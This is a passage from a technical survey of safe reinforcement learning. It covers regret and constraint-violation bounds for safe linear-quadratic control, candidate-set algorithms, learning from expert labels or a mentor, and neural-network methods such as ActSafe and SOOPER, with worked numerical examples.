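where w is random noise with a mean of zero. Each step brings a penalty of qx² + ru², so the agent tries to keep x near zero without using much power. (Control theorists call this penalty a cost, but it does not measure danger.) If a and b are known and there is no safety limit, the best long-run controller is linear, u = −Kx, with a constant K that depends on a, b, q and r.

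*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) adds a safety constraint that the expected next deviation, ax + bu, must stay between two known limits at every step. The agent does not know a or b, and it runs once for T steps without resets. Its regret is the extra penalty it incurs compared with the best safe controller of a given type.

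Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and the limits on x are −1 and 1. If opening a window on a hot day raises x to 3, any control from −8 to −4 is safe. But if the agent knows a exactly but knows only that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it can certify only controls from −6.67 to −5. The control must be at most −5 in case b is 0.4, and at least −6.67 in case b is 0.6.

If b could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent would have to cool by at least 10 in case b is 0.2 and by at most 6.67 in case b is 0.6, so it could not certify any control as safe. Somebody who knew b could easily find a safe control from the same state. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that the agent starts with a known controller that keeps the expected deviation slightly inside the limits from any position the system is likely to reach. They also assume that the agent knows a range for a and a range for b.

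Noise can still push the actual deviation past the limits. If the noise never exceeds 3 in magnitude, limits of ±1 on the expected deviation keep the actual deviation within ±4. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so no controller can guarantee any fixed range. If its standard deviation is 1, a margin of 4.9 between the limits on the expected deviation and those on the actual deviation is enough to keep the actual deviation within range for 10,000 steps with 99% probability.

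The meaning of low regret depends on the controller chosen for comparison. Two earlier algorithms, for bounded noise, had regret of order T^(2/3) against the best linear controller that is always safe. That standard can be easy to meet. With normal noise, x can be arbitrarily large, so the only linear controller that is always safe cancels the whole deviation at every step. In the room, this controller has K = 2. If q = 2, r = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its average penalty is 6 per step. A controller with K = 1 that adjusts its control only as much as needed to stay within the limits has an average penalty of about 4.1. Schiffer and Janson call this more flexible kind a truncated linear controller and compare their agents with it.

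### How enforcing safety supplies information

Their 2024 algorithm for general noise has regret of order T^(2/3):

1. Run the known starting controller for about T^(2/3) steps, adding a small random push up or down each time.
2. Estimate a and b by least squares, and find the best controller for these estimates.
3. Use that controller for a while. Whenever its control would break a limit under some plausible values of a and b, replace it with the nearest control that would not.
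4. Return to step 2, doubling the length of the phase each time.

The rate comes from the same trade-off as in Safe-LUCB, between the length of the exploration phase and the error that remains after it.

Without a safety limit, about √T steps of exploration would be enough. Small errors around the best controller hardly change the penalty, so the loss at each step is proportional to the square of the error. With a limit, the agent has to stay back from it by a distance proportional to the error, so the loss at each step is also proportional to the error. In a run of a million steps, ignoring constants, the error after 1,000 steps of exploration is about 0.03. If the error never improved, the total loss would be about 1,000 without a limit and 32,000 with one.

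Schiffer and Janson showed that the error can improve without further deliberate exploration, because enforcing the limit produces useful data. While the agent uses u = −Kx, the control is a fixed multiple of the deviation, so the agent cannot separate the effects of a and b from the data. With K = 1, the room's true values of a = 1 and b = 0.5 give an expected next deviation of 0.5x, but so would a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. At x = 3, the linear control of −3 would leave an expected deviation of 1.5, which is too high, so the agent has to cool more. If it uses −4, the two pairs of values give different expected deviations, 1.0 and 1.1.

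They call this "free exploration" because safety requires these corrections anyway. If the noise is strong enough to force corrections in a constant fraction of steps, the error shrinks like 1/√t and regret is of order √T. This fraction can be small. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, a controller with K = 1 needs a correction in about one step in 13 if the limits are ±1, but only one step in 1,900 if they are ±2. The theorem covers both cases, but the agent would learn much more slowly in the second.

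*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025), the second part of their work, removes the condition on the noise when comparing with truncated linear controllers. If the noise in the room never exceeds 1, the deviation under K = 1 never exceeds 2 and the controller never needs a correction. The limit then makes no difference, and the √T result for problems without limits applies. After about √T steps of exploration, the algorithm estimates whether the noise is strong enough for the limit to matter and chooses its method accordingly. In borderline cases, the controller needs corrections in at most about T^(−1/4) of the steps, and each adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret, so together they add only about √T.

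No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √T in general, because the unconstrained problem is a special case and already has a lower bound of that order. Nobody knows whether an agent can achieve √T regret, or even T^(2/3), against the best safe controller, since that controller may not be truncated linear.

### More than one dimension

In the one-dimensional problem, an agent that knows a and b always has a safe action, because controls can be as strong as necessary and one step is enough to bring the expected deviation back within the limits. One step is not always enough for a car, whose state includes both position and speed, because braking changes the speed at once but the position only later. Schiffer and Janson left open whether regret of order √T is possible for all types of noise in several dimensions.

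In April 2026, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*, proved √T regret in any number of dimensions, but under a different constraint. At every step, each linear limit on the state and control must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their result also requires the following:

- The noise is normally distributed, affects every dimension of the state and has a known covariance.
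- The agent knows a linear controller that keeps the system stable and meets the constraint with some room to spare.
- The agent knows a bound on the size of the matrices that take the place of a and b.
- The run is long enough.

When the noise is normally distributed, a limit on the probability of a large deviation becomes a limit on the state's variance. For example, a deviation with mean zero stays below 3 with 99% probability only if its standard deviation is at most 3/2.33 = 1.29, which is a variance of 1.66. The algorithm therefore chooses target variances and covariances for the state and control, and derives the controller from them.

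The algorithm first finds the target with the lowest penalty under favourable assumptions about the dynamics. It then mixes this target with the variances of the known safe controller until the mixture passes a pessimistic test. Suppose the favourable target could mean a variance of 1.9 and the known controller has a variance of 1.2. A mixture with 66% weight on the favourable target gives 1.66, which passes. SLUCB-QVI's proof uses a similar step, moving from the best safe action towards the known one. The algorithm also changes its target gradually so that the real variance stays close to it at every step.

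This guarantee is weaker in one respect than Schiffer and Janson's. The probability in the constraint averages over all possible noise since the start, so if noise has already carried the system far outside its normal range, the controller need not bring the expected position back within the limits at the next step. The constraint also applies to each step separately, as in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, so breaches can add up over a long run. Hutchinson and colleagues measure regret against the best linear controller that meets the same constraint.

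### Keeping a way back

The backward definition starts from the last step, which a system that runs indefinitely doesn't have. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last step with a known safe set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system forever. It also allows non-linear dynamics, which the agent learns with Gaussian processes.

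The agent repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Each plan must respect the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible version of the dynamics. To explore, the agent picks a plan that, under at least one plausible version, passes through a state where the agent is still very uncertain about the dynamics. It then either reaches that state and collects data there, or ends up somewhere else and learns that the version it assumed was wrong. After a bounded number of such plans, no safe plan leads to a state where the agent is still very uncertain.

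A second version explores only as far as needed to earn reward. It can replan on the way, so the agent does not have to return to the safe set each time, though it must always be able to. It stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward still possible.

With high probability, the agent respects the limits throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, without resets. This result does not bound regret, and it requires bounded noise, a sufficiently accurate model inside the safe set and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, a kind of bound that engineers find hard to supply for SafeOpt. Like SafeOpt, the agent has difficulty with separate safe regions, because it finds only policies it can reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

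### When safe control reveals enough

Saligrama's examples of unavoidable linear regret include a linear system with a quadratic penalty, so linearity alone does not explain the success with LQR. In those examples, informative actions permanently use up a safety margin. In the heated room, the same limits apply at every step, and a correction today does not reduce the correction allowed tomorrow. Noise also keeps moving the room into states that require informative corrections.

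The evidence can therefore grow without limit. Suppose a controller with K = 1 makes only the smallest necessary corrections in the room, with limits of ±1 and normal noise of standard deviation 1. Each correction gives little evidence about whether a and b are 1 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.4, but over a million steps the evidence adds up to about 140 on Saligrama's logarithmic scale. By his standard, an agent needs about 28 in a run of that length before it can safely act as if one possibility were false. The device with limited thermal headroom supplies at most 1.

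## Learning when no safe action is known

Every strictly safe agent described so far was given a safe action or policy to start with. Without one, the agent has to guess its first action, like the doctor who has ten drugs and doesn't know which is safe. It can either accept some unsafe actions and try to keep their total excess small, or ask someone who already knows what is dangerous.

### Trying whatever might be safe

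An agent that accepts violations chooses from the candidate set instead of the certified set, so it may try any action that its data have not yet shown to be unsafe. Early violations are part of the method, because the agent learns from them which actions to drop.

In the dosing example, after 25 patients at a dose of 0.2, a strictly safe agent would raise the dose to 0.4, while an agent that uses the candidate set would raise it to 0.67. The mean cost at 0.67 is 0.53, a third above the limit, but each reading there is 11 times as informative as one at 0.2. If the next 25 patients receive 0.67 and the estimated slope stays at 0.8, the lowest plausible slope rises from 0.6 to 0.74 and the agent lowers the dose to 0.54. The mean cost is then 0.43, 8% above the limit.

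The dose approaches 0.5 from above, so nearly every patient receives slightly too much. The extra benefit also makes the regret negative. But the agent can't get stuck as a strictly safe agent can. If the only options are a dose of 0 and a 0.5 tablet that can't be split, the agent gives the first patient the tablet because it has no evidence that the tablet is unsafe.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, built an algorithm called SUCBVI on this principle. It handles problems with a finite number of states, where the cost depends only on the state. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

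1. Estimate the cost of each state and subtract a margin of error. Mark the state as unsafe only if the result is still above τ.
2. List the next states that each action has led to so far. These lists start empty, so at first every action looks safe.
3. Work backwards from the last step, and also mark any state where every action has led to a marked state.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest optimistic score among those that have never led to a marked state. If there are none, ignore the costs and choose the highest score overall.

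The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist. Some states may have no safe action, as long as the agent can avoid them from the start.

### How much violation this allows

With high probability, SUCBVI's positive violation is of order √(ST) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T steps in episodes of length H.

The √(ST) term comes from errors in the cost estimates. After n visits to a state, the error is about 1/√n, so a state that the agent still considers safe can exceed the limit by only about that much. Adding this up over all visits to all states gives about √(ST). The other term arises because an action that has always led to safe states may lead to a new, dangerous one. This can happen at most S²AH times, once for each combination of step, state, action and next state, and each time it can make up to H steps unsafe.

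Many later bounds have the same square-root growth. The table shows what it means if the total violation is exactly √K after K episodes.

| Episodes (K) | Total violation | Average per episode | Most steps that can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more | Most steps that can exceed it by 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

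The bound on total violation improves if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap g. The agent then needs about 1/g² visits to rule out a state that exceeds the limit by g, and those visits add up to a violation of about 1/g. The total violation is of order S/g + S²AH², which grows with T only through logarithmic factors.

Without such a gap, no algorithm can do much better. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an agent's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, its expected violation is of order √(ST) on at least one problem. This condition is mild, because the agent can lose about 4% of the maximum possible reward however long it runs. The hard problem depends on T, and its costs must lie closer to the limit as T grows, because otherwise the bound for a fixed gap would apply.

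Xiong and colleagues also show that keeping violation low can reduce reward. For some sets of problems, an agent that ignores safety can have regret of only about T^(1/4), or 32 after a million steps. Any agent that keeps its expected violation within order √T must have regret of at least order √T on at least one problem in the set, which is 1,000 after a million steps, ignoring constants. SUCBVI's regret also grows like √T, given as √(H³SAT) in the abstract but √(H²SAT) in the theorem. The usual argument gives the larger figure when transition probabilities differ between steps, as they do in this model.

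A bound on total violation doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe. To provide that guarantee, the paper offers a variant that first explores without any reward. It stops once its model is good enough for any reward function chosen later. The best policy according to this model then has an expected violation of at most ε per episode and earns a reward within ε of the best safe policy's. For small ε, the number of episodes needed grows like 1/ε².

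### A penalty that never falls

SUCBVI keeps a separate cost estimate for every state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, extended the approach to linear MDPs with an algorithm named LSVI-AE (AE for "aggressive exploration"). It requires every state to have a safe action, but the agent isn't told which action is safe.

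The agent gives each action the score

optimistic value − Z × max(0, optimistic cost − τ)

and takes the action with the highest score. The optimistic cost is the lowest cost still plausible. Actions in the candidate set therefore pay no penalty, and the others pay in proportion to the excess that the data have already established.

The weight Z grows with every violation and is at least k in episode k. Unlike the weight in a primal-dual method, it never falls after a cautious episode. In episode 1,000 of a problem with ten steps, Z is at least 1,000, while no action can be worth more than 10. The agent therefore chooses an action outside the candidate set only if the established excess is at most 10/1,000 = 0.01. The total effect of these exceptions grows logarithmically with K.

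Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √(d³H⁴K) for d features, the same as in ordinary LSVI-UCB and without the factor 1/Δ that strict safety adds. For linear costs, Wei and colleagues give a positive violation of order H√(dK). This may be too low, because the standard argument applied to the margins of error printed in the paper gives Hd√K, which is larger by a factor of √d. For costs described by a Gaussian process, the violation is of order Hγ√K, where γ again measures how much the readings could reveal about the cost function. Their lower bounds for linear costs are Hd√(HK) for regret and √(HK) for violation, so growth with √K is unavoidable.

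In a simulation on Frozen Lake, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored safety, with a much lower safety cost. A primal-dual method made little progress. Wei and colleagues gave each of the 400 combinations of square and move its own feature, so the agent couldn't infer from the features which moves had similar effects. Amani and colleagues had built that information into their features for the same game. The run lasted only 1,000 episodes of 15 steps each.

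### How hard it is to rule out an unsafe action

Some unsafe actions are much harder to identify than others. In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues published SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), an algorithm whose regret bound includes a measure of this difficulty. Like SUCBVI, it works with a finite number of states and uses the backward definition of safety, but it also lets costs depend on the action and the step. An action stays in the candidate set if its lowest plausible cost is within the limit and every next state observed so far still has a candidate action. With high probability, this set never loses a safe action.

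The number of tries needed to rule out an unsafe action depends on why it is unsafe:

- If its own cost exceeds the limit by g, the difficulty is 1/g².
- If it is unsafe because it can lead to a dead end, the difficulty is that of ruling out every action there, divided by the probability of reaching the dead end. If there are several dead ends, the easiest one counts.

The identification term C is the sum of these difficulties over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. In the drone example, both actions in the gorge are unsafe, with costs of 0.7 and 0.9 against a limit of 0.4. Their combined difficulty is 1/0.3² + 1/0.5², or about 15. Entering the valley always leads to the gorge, so its difficulty is also about 15. The low path leads there only 1% of the time, so its difficulty is about 1,500. C is therefore about 1,530, and almost all of it comes from the low path.

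Up to logarithmic factors, SVAE's regret is at most of order

√(SAH × min(V, K × Var*)) + S√(AH³ × min(K, C)) + S²AH²

Var* is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy. V is the variance the agent encounters, counting each episode only until its first unsafe action. The drone's safe route involves no randomness, so if the rewards are also fixed, Var* is zero and the first term disappears. The agent's regret then stops growing with √K after about C episodes, although it may already be large by then.

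For some problems, Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAHKv) + √(SAH × min(K, C)), where v is roughly Var*. Both kinds of difficulty are therefore unavoidable, but the term that depends on C is larger in the upper bound by a factor of H√S, which is 100 with 25 states and 20 steps.

Positive violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². This is larger than SUCBVI's because the agent must learn SAH separate costs instead of S. If all excessive costs exceed the limit by at least g, violation is of order SAH/g + S²AH², again up to logarithmic factors.

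### What SVAE did in simulation

The largest test used a 5 × 5 grid with episodes of 20 steps. The agent had to reach a goal on the other side without making moves that might cross a dangerous stretch of the middle. Moves went in the intended direction 80% to 95% of the time. The limit on mean cost was 0.6, and the dangerous moves had mean costs between 0.7 and 0.85. The figures are averages over eight versions of the grid after 10,000 episodes.

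| Algorithm | Strong regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| SVAE | 1,428 | 1,426 |
| SUCBVI | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V, which ignores safety | 34,020 | 2,816 |

SVAE's violation fell from 0.383 per episode in the first 500 episodes to 0.0474 in the last 500. Each dangerous move exceeds the limit by 0.1 to 0.25, so even at the end the agent made such a move every two to five episodes. It also earned slightly more reward than the best safe policy (10.553 against 10.476 per episode) because it was still breaking the limit.

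The theorem alone gives no useful limit on violation for this grid, because S²AH² is one million, while the violation in 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 80,000 if costs are at most 1. Zuo and colleagues tuned the algorithm for each kind of test. On the grid, they multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.0003 and the margin for costs by 0.3, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the version they ran.

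Smaller tests support the formula for difficulty. In one, an attractive action sometimes led to a dead end. When the probability of this was lowered from 40% to 5%, the agent tried the action 932 times before ruling it out, up from 117. It still reached the dead end about 47 times, and the violation stayed about the same, at 9.3. In a separate series with the probability fixed at 20%, halving the excess cost from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the number of tries from 296 to 1,057 and the violation from 11.9 to 21.4.

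In another test, a tempting first move led to a dangerous state three moves later. SVAE works backwards from such states, so once it had ruled out both actions there, it never made the first move again. A version that judged each action only by its own cost went back an average of 9,910 times, and its violation was 1,994 instead of 12. Adapting to variance helped much less, preventing only about one poor choice in 10,000 episodes in the test designed to measure it.

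### When each attempt gives an exact answer

The square-root growth in violation comes from noise, which is absent from the problem that Reboul and colleagues studied in October 2026. In their problem, each attempt reveals an exact score, and the action is valid if the score is positive. The score is a linear function of d known features with unknown weights. They have in mind tasks such as designing a building, where a long simulation determines whether a change meets the requirements. An invalid action ends the episode with no further reward, but the next episode starts normally.

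The agent then makes at most d invalid attempts, however long learning lasts, provided it never tries an action that it could already know to be invalid. If an action's features are a linear combination of those already tried, its score is the same combination of known scores, so the agent can calculate it exactly. The agent can be unsure of a score only if the features point in a new direction, and there are only d independent directions. In the example with drugs P and Q, exact readings would reveal each drug's slope after one dose, so there could be at most two overdoses, one for each drug, however many patients were in the trial.

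If the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, its regret is at most Hd. On the worst problems, no algorithm can keep expected regret below H(d − 1)/4 over a long run. With H = 10 steps and d = 5 features, these bounds are 50 and 10. If the agent must also learn the rewards and transitions, learning the valid actions adds a term to the ordinary regret bound, whereas strict safety multiplies that bound by 1/Δ. The proof also adds a term of order H√T to account for random variation, where T here is the number of episodes.

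The timing of mistakes matters as well as their number, because a mistake at the start of an episode loses more reward than one at the end. Suppose the agent can test the same feature direction at either point. An optimistic agent may keep testing at the start, in pursuit of the largest reward, and lose the whole episode each time. A better plan collects most of the reward by a valid route and runs the test at the last step. Reboul and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans this way by giving each test a bonus. In simulations with 1,000 random problems, it did only slightly better than the optimistic algorithm when both started with no knowledge of which actions were valid. The advantage was larger when both started with an estimate of the valid actions, learned from a similar task.

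### Asking for safety labels between episodes

An agent that must never take an unsafe action can't learn about danger from its own mistakes, so it needs another source of information. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses an expert. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down the stairs or run over electrical cords. Its owner can't watch every move, but can look at recorded situations afterwards and say whether a given action would have been safe.

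SABRE requires the agent to start with a policy that it knows to be safe in every state, though this policy can be as simple as not moving or handing control to an expert. In the dosing example, dose 0 is enough as a fallback because the agent can ask about doses it has never given.

The agent also starts with a family of possible safety rules, one of which must be correct. It then repeats these steps:

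1. Keep only the rules that agree with all the labels so far. Allow only policies that are safe under every one of them, plus the fallback.
2. Among the allowed policies, find one that is likely to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
3. Run this policy for a batch of episodes. Afterwards, ask the expert about the doubtful actions in the states it visited.

In step 2, the agent can use any reinforcement learning algorithm that finds nearly optimal policies and never runs a policy outside the allowed set. The agent deliberately seeks disagreement because pursuing only reward might take it a very long time to reach the states it needs to ask about. It updates the set of allowed policies H times, once for each step of an episode. After each update, it has learned what is safe one step further along any safe route.

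If the expert is always right and the family contains the true rule, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, whereas under strict safety this is only very likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's.

Yes-or-no labels contain less information than cost readings. A reading of 0.16 at dose 0.2 suggests a slope of 0.8, but the label "safe" at 0.2 doesn't show whether 0.3 is safe. Even so, the agent needs few labels. In the dosing example, ten well-chosen questions would locate the largest safe dose to within 0.001, because each answer can halve the remaining range. SABRE chooses its questions less selectively, but the number of labels still grows only like H² log(1/ε), up to other logarithmic factors. The number of episodes grows at least like H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about three times as many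 labels but at least 100 times as many episodes. Beyond the basic assumptions, these bounds require a simple enough family of rules and a limited number of policies that can cover the states that matter.

Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial task with four actions and five steps. In five runs of 7,000 episodes, the agent took no unsafe actions and asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Its reward was negative for most of training because it first took a low-reward route where it could learn more about safety. The theorem does not bound the reward lost during this phase.

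### Asking a mentor what to do

An agent that has only one attempt cannot use answers that arrive between episodes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help before it acts. The mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, and the agent does the same. The agent has no known safe action to fall back on, and it never observes how dangerous its own choices were.

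In each round, the payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of these payoffs, so the regret is

regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

Under this measure, the total extra risk has to approach zero as the run gets longer, while ordinary regret bounds require this only of the average per round. A low average is not enough because risk accumulates. If every round has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

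To learn from the mentor, the agent must be able to transfer advice between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even then, the agent cannot in general become independent safely. If an agent asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds, then on some problem it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, although the mentor would certainly avoid one. For example, each situation could be a random number between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help identify it in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action can have an average risk of only 1 in 40,000.

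Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about no more than a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if the run continued after each one, so the chance of none is roughly 1 in 77,000.

This example depends on a mentor whose behaviour follows no simple rule. Much better results are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the family can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For rules of the form "treat if blood pressure is above x", it is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are partly random. If an adversary can choose them freely, the proof instead requires a finite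 Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner.

Under either condition, the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both go to zero. The agent gives each policy in the family a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a policy picked at random according to these weights. It asks for help at random times and whenever it has no record of the mentor choosing the policy's proposed action in a similar situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

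### Mistakes that change the future

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent with the mentor in the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to decision processes in which the agent also collects reward and its actions determine what happens next. There are no episodes, so the agent can never return to the start. A single mistake may leave it in a bad state for the rest of the run, and its regret includes everything the mentor would have earned elsewhere.

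In the proof, every harmful departure from the mentor's path counts as a possible catastrophe. Let r be the total extra probability of such departures over T steps. Each one can reduce the reward by at most T, so the expected loss is at most about rT. If r approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step. For n features, both regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

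Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019), assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, but the number of questions rises quickly with the number of features. Covering a line of length 1 with points 0.1 apart takes about ten points, but covering a space with ten features at the same spacing takes about ten billion. The table gives the rates for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

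| Features (n) | 2024: extra risk of catastrophe | 2024: share of rounds with a question | 2025: average reward lost per step | 2025: share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

With ten features, the guarantee has little value in a run of this length. Plaut and colleagues call their rates "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is, full observation of the state, and a known family of policies that includes the mentor's. It learns only from the mentor's answers, not from its own experience. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

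### What each approach costs

| Approach | What the agent needs at the start | Unsafe actions during learning | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate sets (SUCBVI, LSVI-AE, SVAE) | a safe policy must exist, and for LSVI-AE a safe action in every state | total excess of order √K | none |
| Exact feedback (masked MDPs) | features that determine which actions are valid | at most d | none |
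| Safety labels (SABRE) | a safe fallback policy and a family containing the true safety rule | none | labels grow like log(1/ε) |
| A mentor (2024 and 2025) | a family containing the mentor's policy and a measure of similarity | extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero | questions grow almost as fast as T if there are many features |

Candidate sets are the easiest to run, because they need only cost readings. They suit harms that are roughly proportional to how far the cost exceeds its limit, such as slight extra wear on a machine, but not harms that stop the agent from continuing, because their bounds depend on each episode starting normally whatever happened in the last one. Exact feedback reduces the number of mistakes to a constant, but one of those mistakes may still be intolerable.

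SABRE avoids mistakes with relatively little human work, provided that experts can judge recorded situations correctly and the agent has a fallback. A mentor can help even when there is no fallback and nothing can be reset, but must be available at every step. The agent also inherits the mentor's errors, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor.

An expert could instead name a safe action in every state before learning starts, as SLUCB-QVI requires, and the agent would need no further help. But with the unsplittable tablet, knowing that dose 0 is safe doesn't help the agent make progress, while one correct answer about the tablet solves the problem.

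## What has been achieved with neural networks and physical systems

The strongest guarantees so far require a short list of known features, a small number of states or a well-chosen kernel. A walking robot or a car with a camera offers none of these, so engineers usually train neural networks to predict costs and the effects of actions.

Unlike linear models, neural networks have no formula for the uncertainty about actions the agent has never tried. The usual substitute is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as the margin of error. But the predictions can all be close together and still be wrong, just as a straight line fitted to small doses can miss a steep rise in toxicity at larger ones.

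### ActSafe: certifying whole policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to cover both cases. Its algorithm learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes and certifies whole policies instead of single actions. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the certified policy that should visit the most uncertain situations. It then switches to the certified policy with the highest reward.

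With high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps the expected total cost of an episode within a budget, and the final policy is nearly optimal. The theorem doesn't bound how much reward the agent gives up in the first stage.

A new policy joins the certified set if the pessimistic cost of an already certified policy, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, is within the budget. This allowance can exceed the highest possible cost of an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and costs and next states change by at most 1 per unit of action. If two policies differ by 0.01 in every action, the allowance is about 1,000, while an episode can cost at most 100. The allowance falls to 1 only if the policies differ by about 0.00001.

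The practical version doesn't work through the set in such tiny steps. It can use Dreamer, a neural-network system that learns from images to predict what will happen. On tasks with image input, As and colleagues report "significantly fewer constraint violations" than other methods, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

### SOOPER: handing over to a cautious policy

SOOPER, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, removes the separate exploration stage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy, the prior, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent also trains a more ambitious policy. Before each action that this second policy proposes, the agent checks whether

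cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the prior < budget

If so, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior chooses. Later costs count for less, by a discount factor γ per step.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the forecast for a proposed action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take it. If the forecast is 7, the total is 11 and the prior takes over. The agent can take actions the prior would never take, as long as the prior could still finish the episode within budget.

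The agent makes its forecast pessimistic by simulating the prior in its learned model and adding a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the model's uncertainty at that step. This avoids searching for the worst plausible dynamics, which are usually too hard to compute.

The agent also trains the ambitious policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain situations leads it to collect data that later let it relax the forecast.

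Under a limit on an episode's expected cost, individual actions can still be dangerous and individual episodes can still exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, for example, the agent may start with an action that costs 8 if the rest of the episode is forecast to cost less than 2. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as an open problem.

### What SOOPER's theorems require

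With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER stays within its expected-cost budget in every episode, provided that:

- the noise is Gaussian;
- the agent knows how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change;
- the agent knows a bound on the norm of the dynamics, which is as hard to supply as for SafeOpt;
- the prior stays within budget under all dynamics that are plausible at the start, and the true dynamics are among them.

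The main proof treats costs and rewards as known, but an extension covers the case where the agent has to learn them.

Wendl and colleagues prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from its data. They measure regret against the best policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Unlike the ActSafe theorem, theirs bounds the reward lost throughout learning. But even if Γ stayed at 10, Γ^(7/2) would be about 3,200, and the bound would fall below N only after ten million episodes, ignoring constants.

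The safety theorem also sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. Suppose there are four state variables, costs and the kernel are at most 1, γ is 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the confidence margin is three standard deviations. The formula then multiplies uncertainty by about 8,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 8.9 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1, so the prior would almost always determine the action.

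Wendl and colleagues ran a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks and treats this multiplier as a setting. On one task, they found that larger values kept the agent within budget more reliably and smaller values brought more reward. They also found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in the situations they tested. An engineer can compare predictions with outcomes only in situations the system has already encountered, but safety depends on the estimates for those it hasn't.

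### Simulations and a real race car

In simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained each prior on slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the correct ones. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a moving cart, making a humanoid walk, and steering past obstacles to a goal. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, another method that falls back on a safe policy, and with two standard episode-budget methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All methods started from the same prior.

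SOOPER stayed within budget on every task and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The researchers ran each experiment five times and usually measured cost as an average over 128 episodes. This average matches the theorem, but it can hide individual episodes that exceeded the budget.

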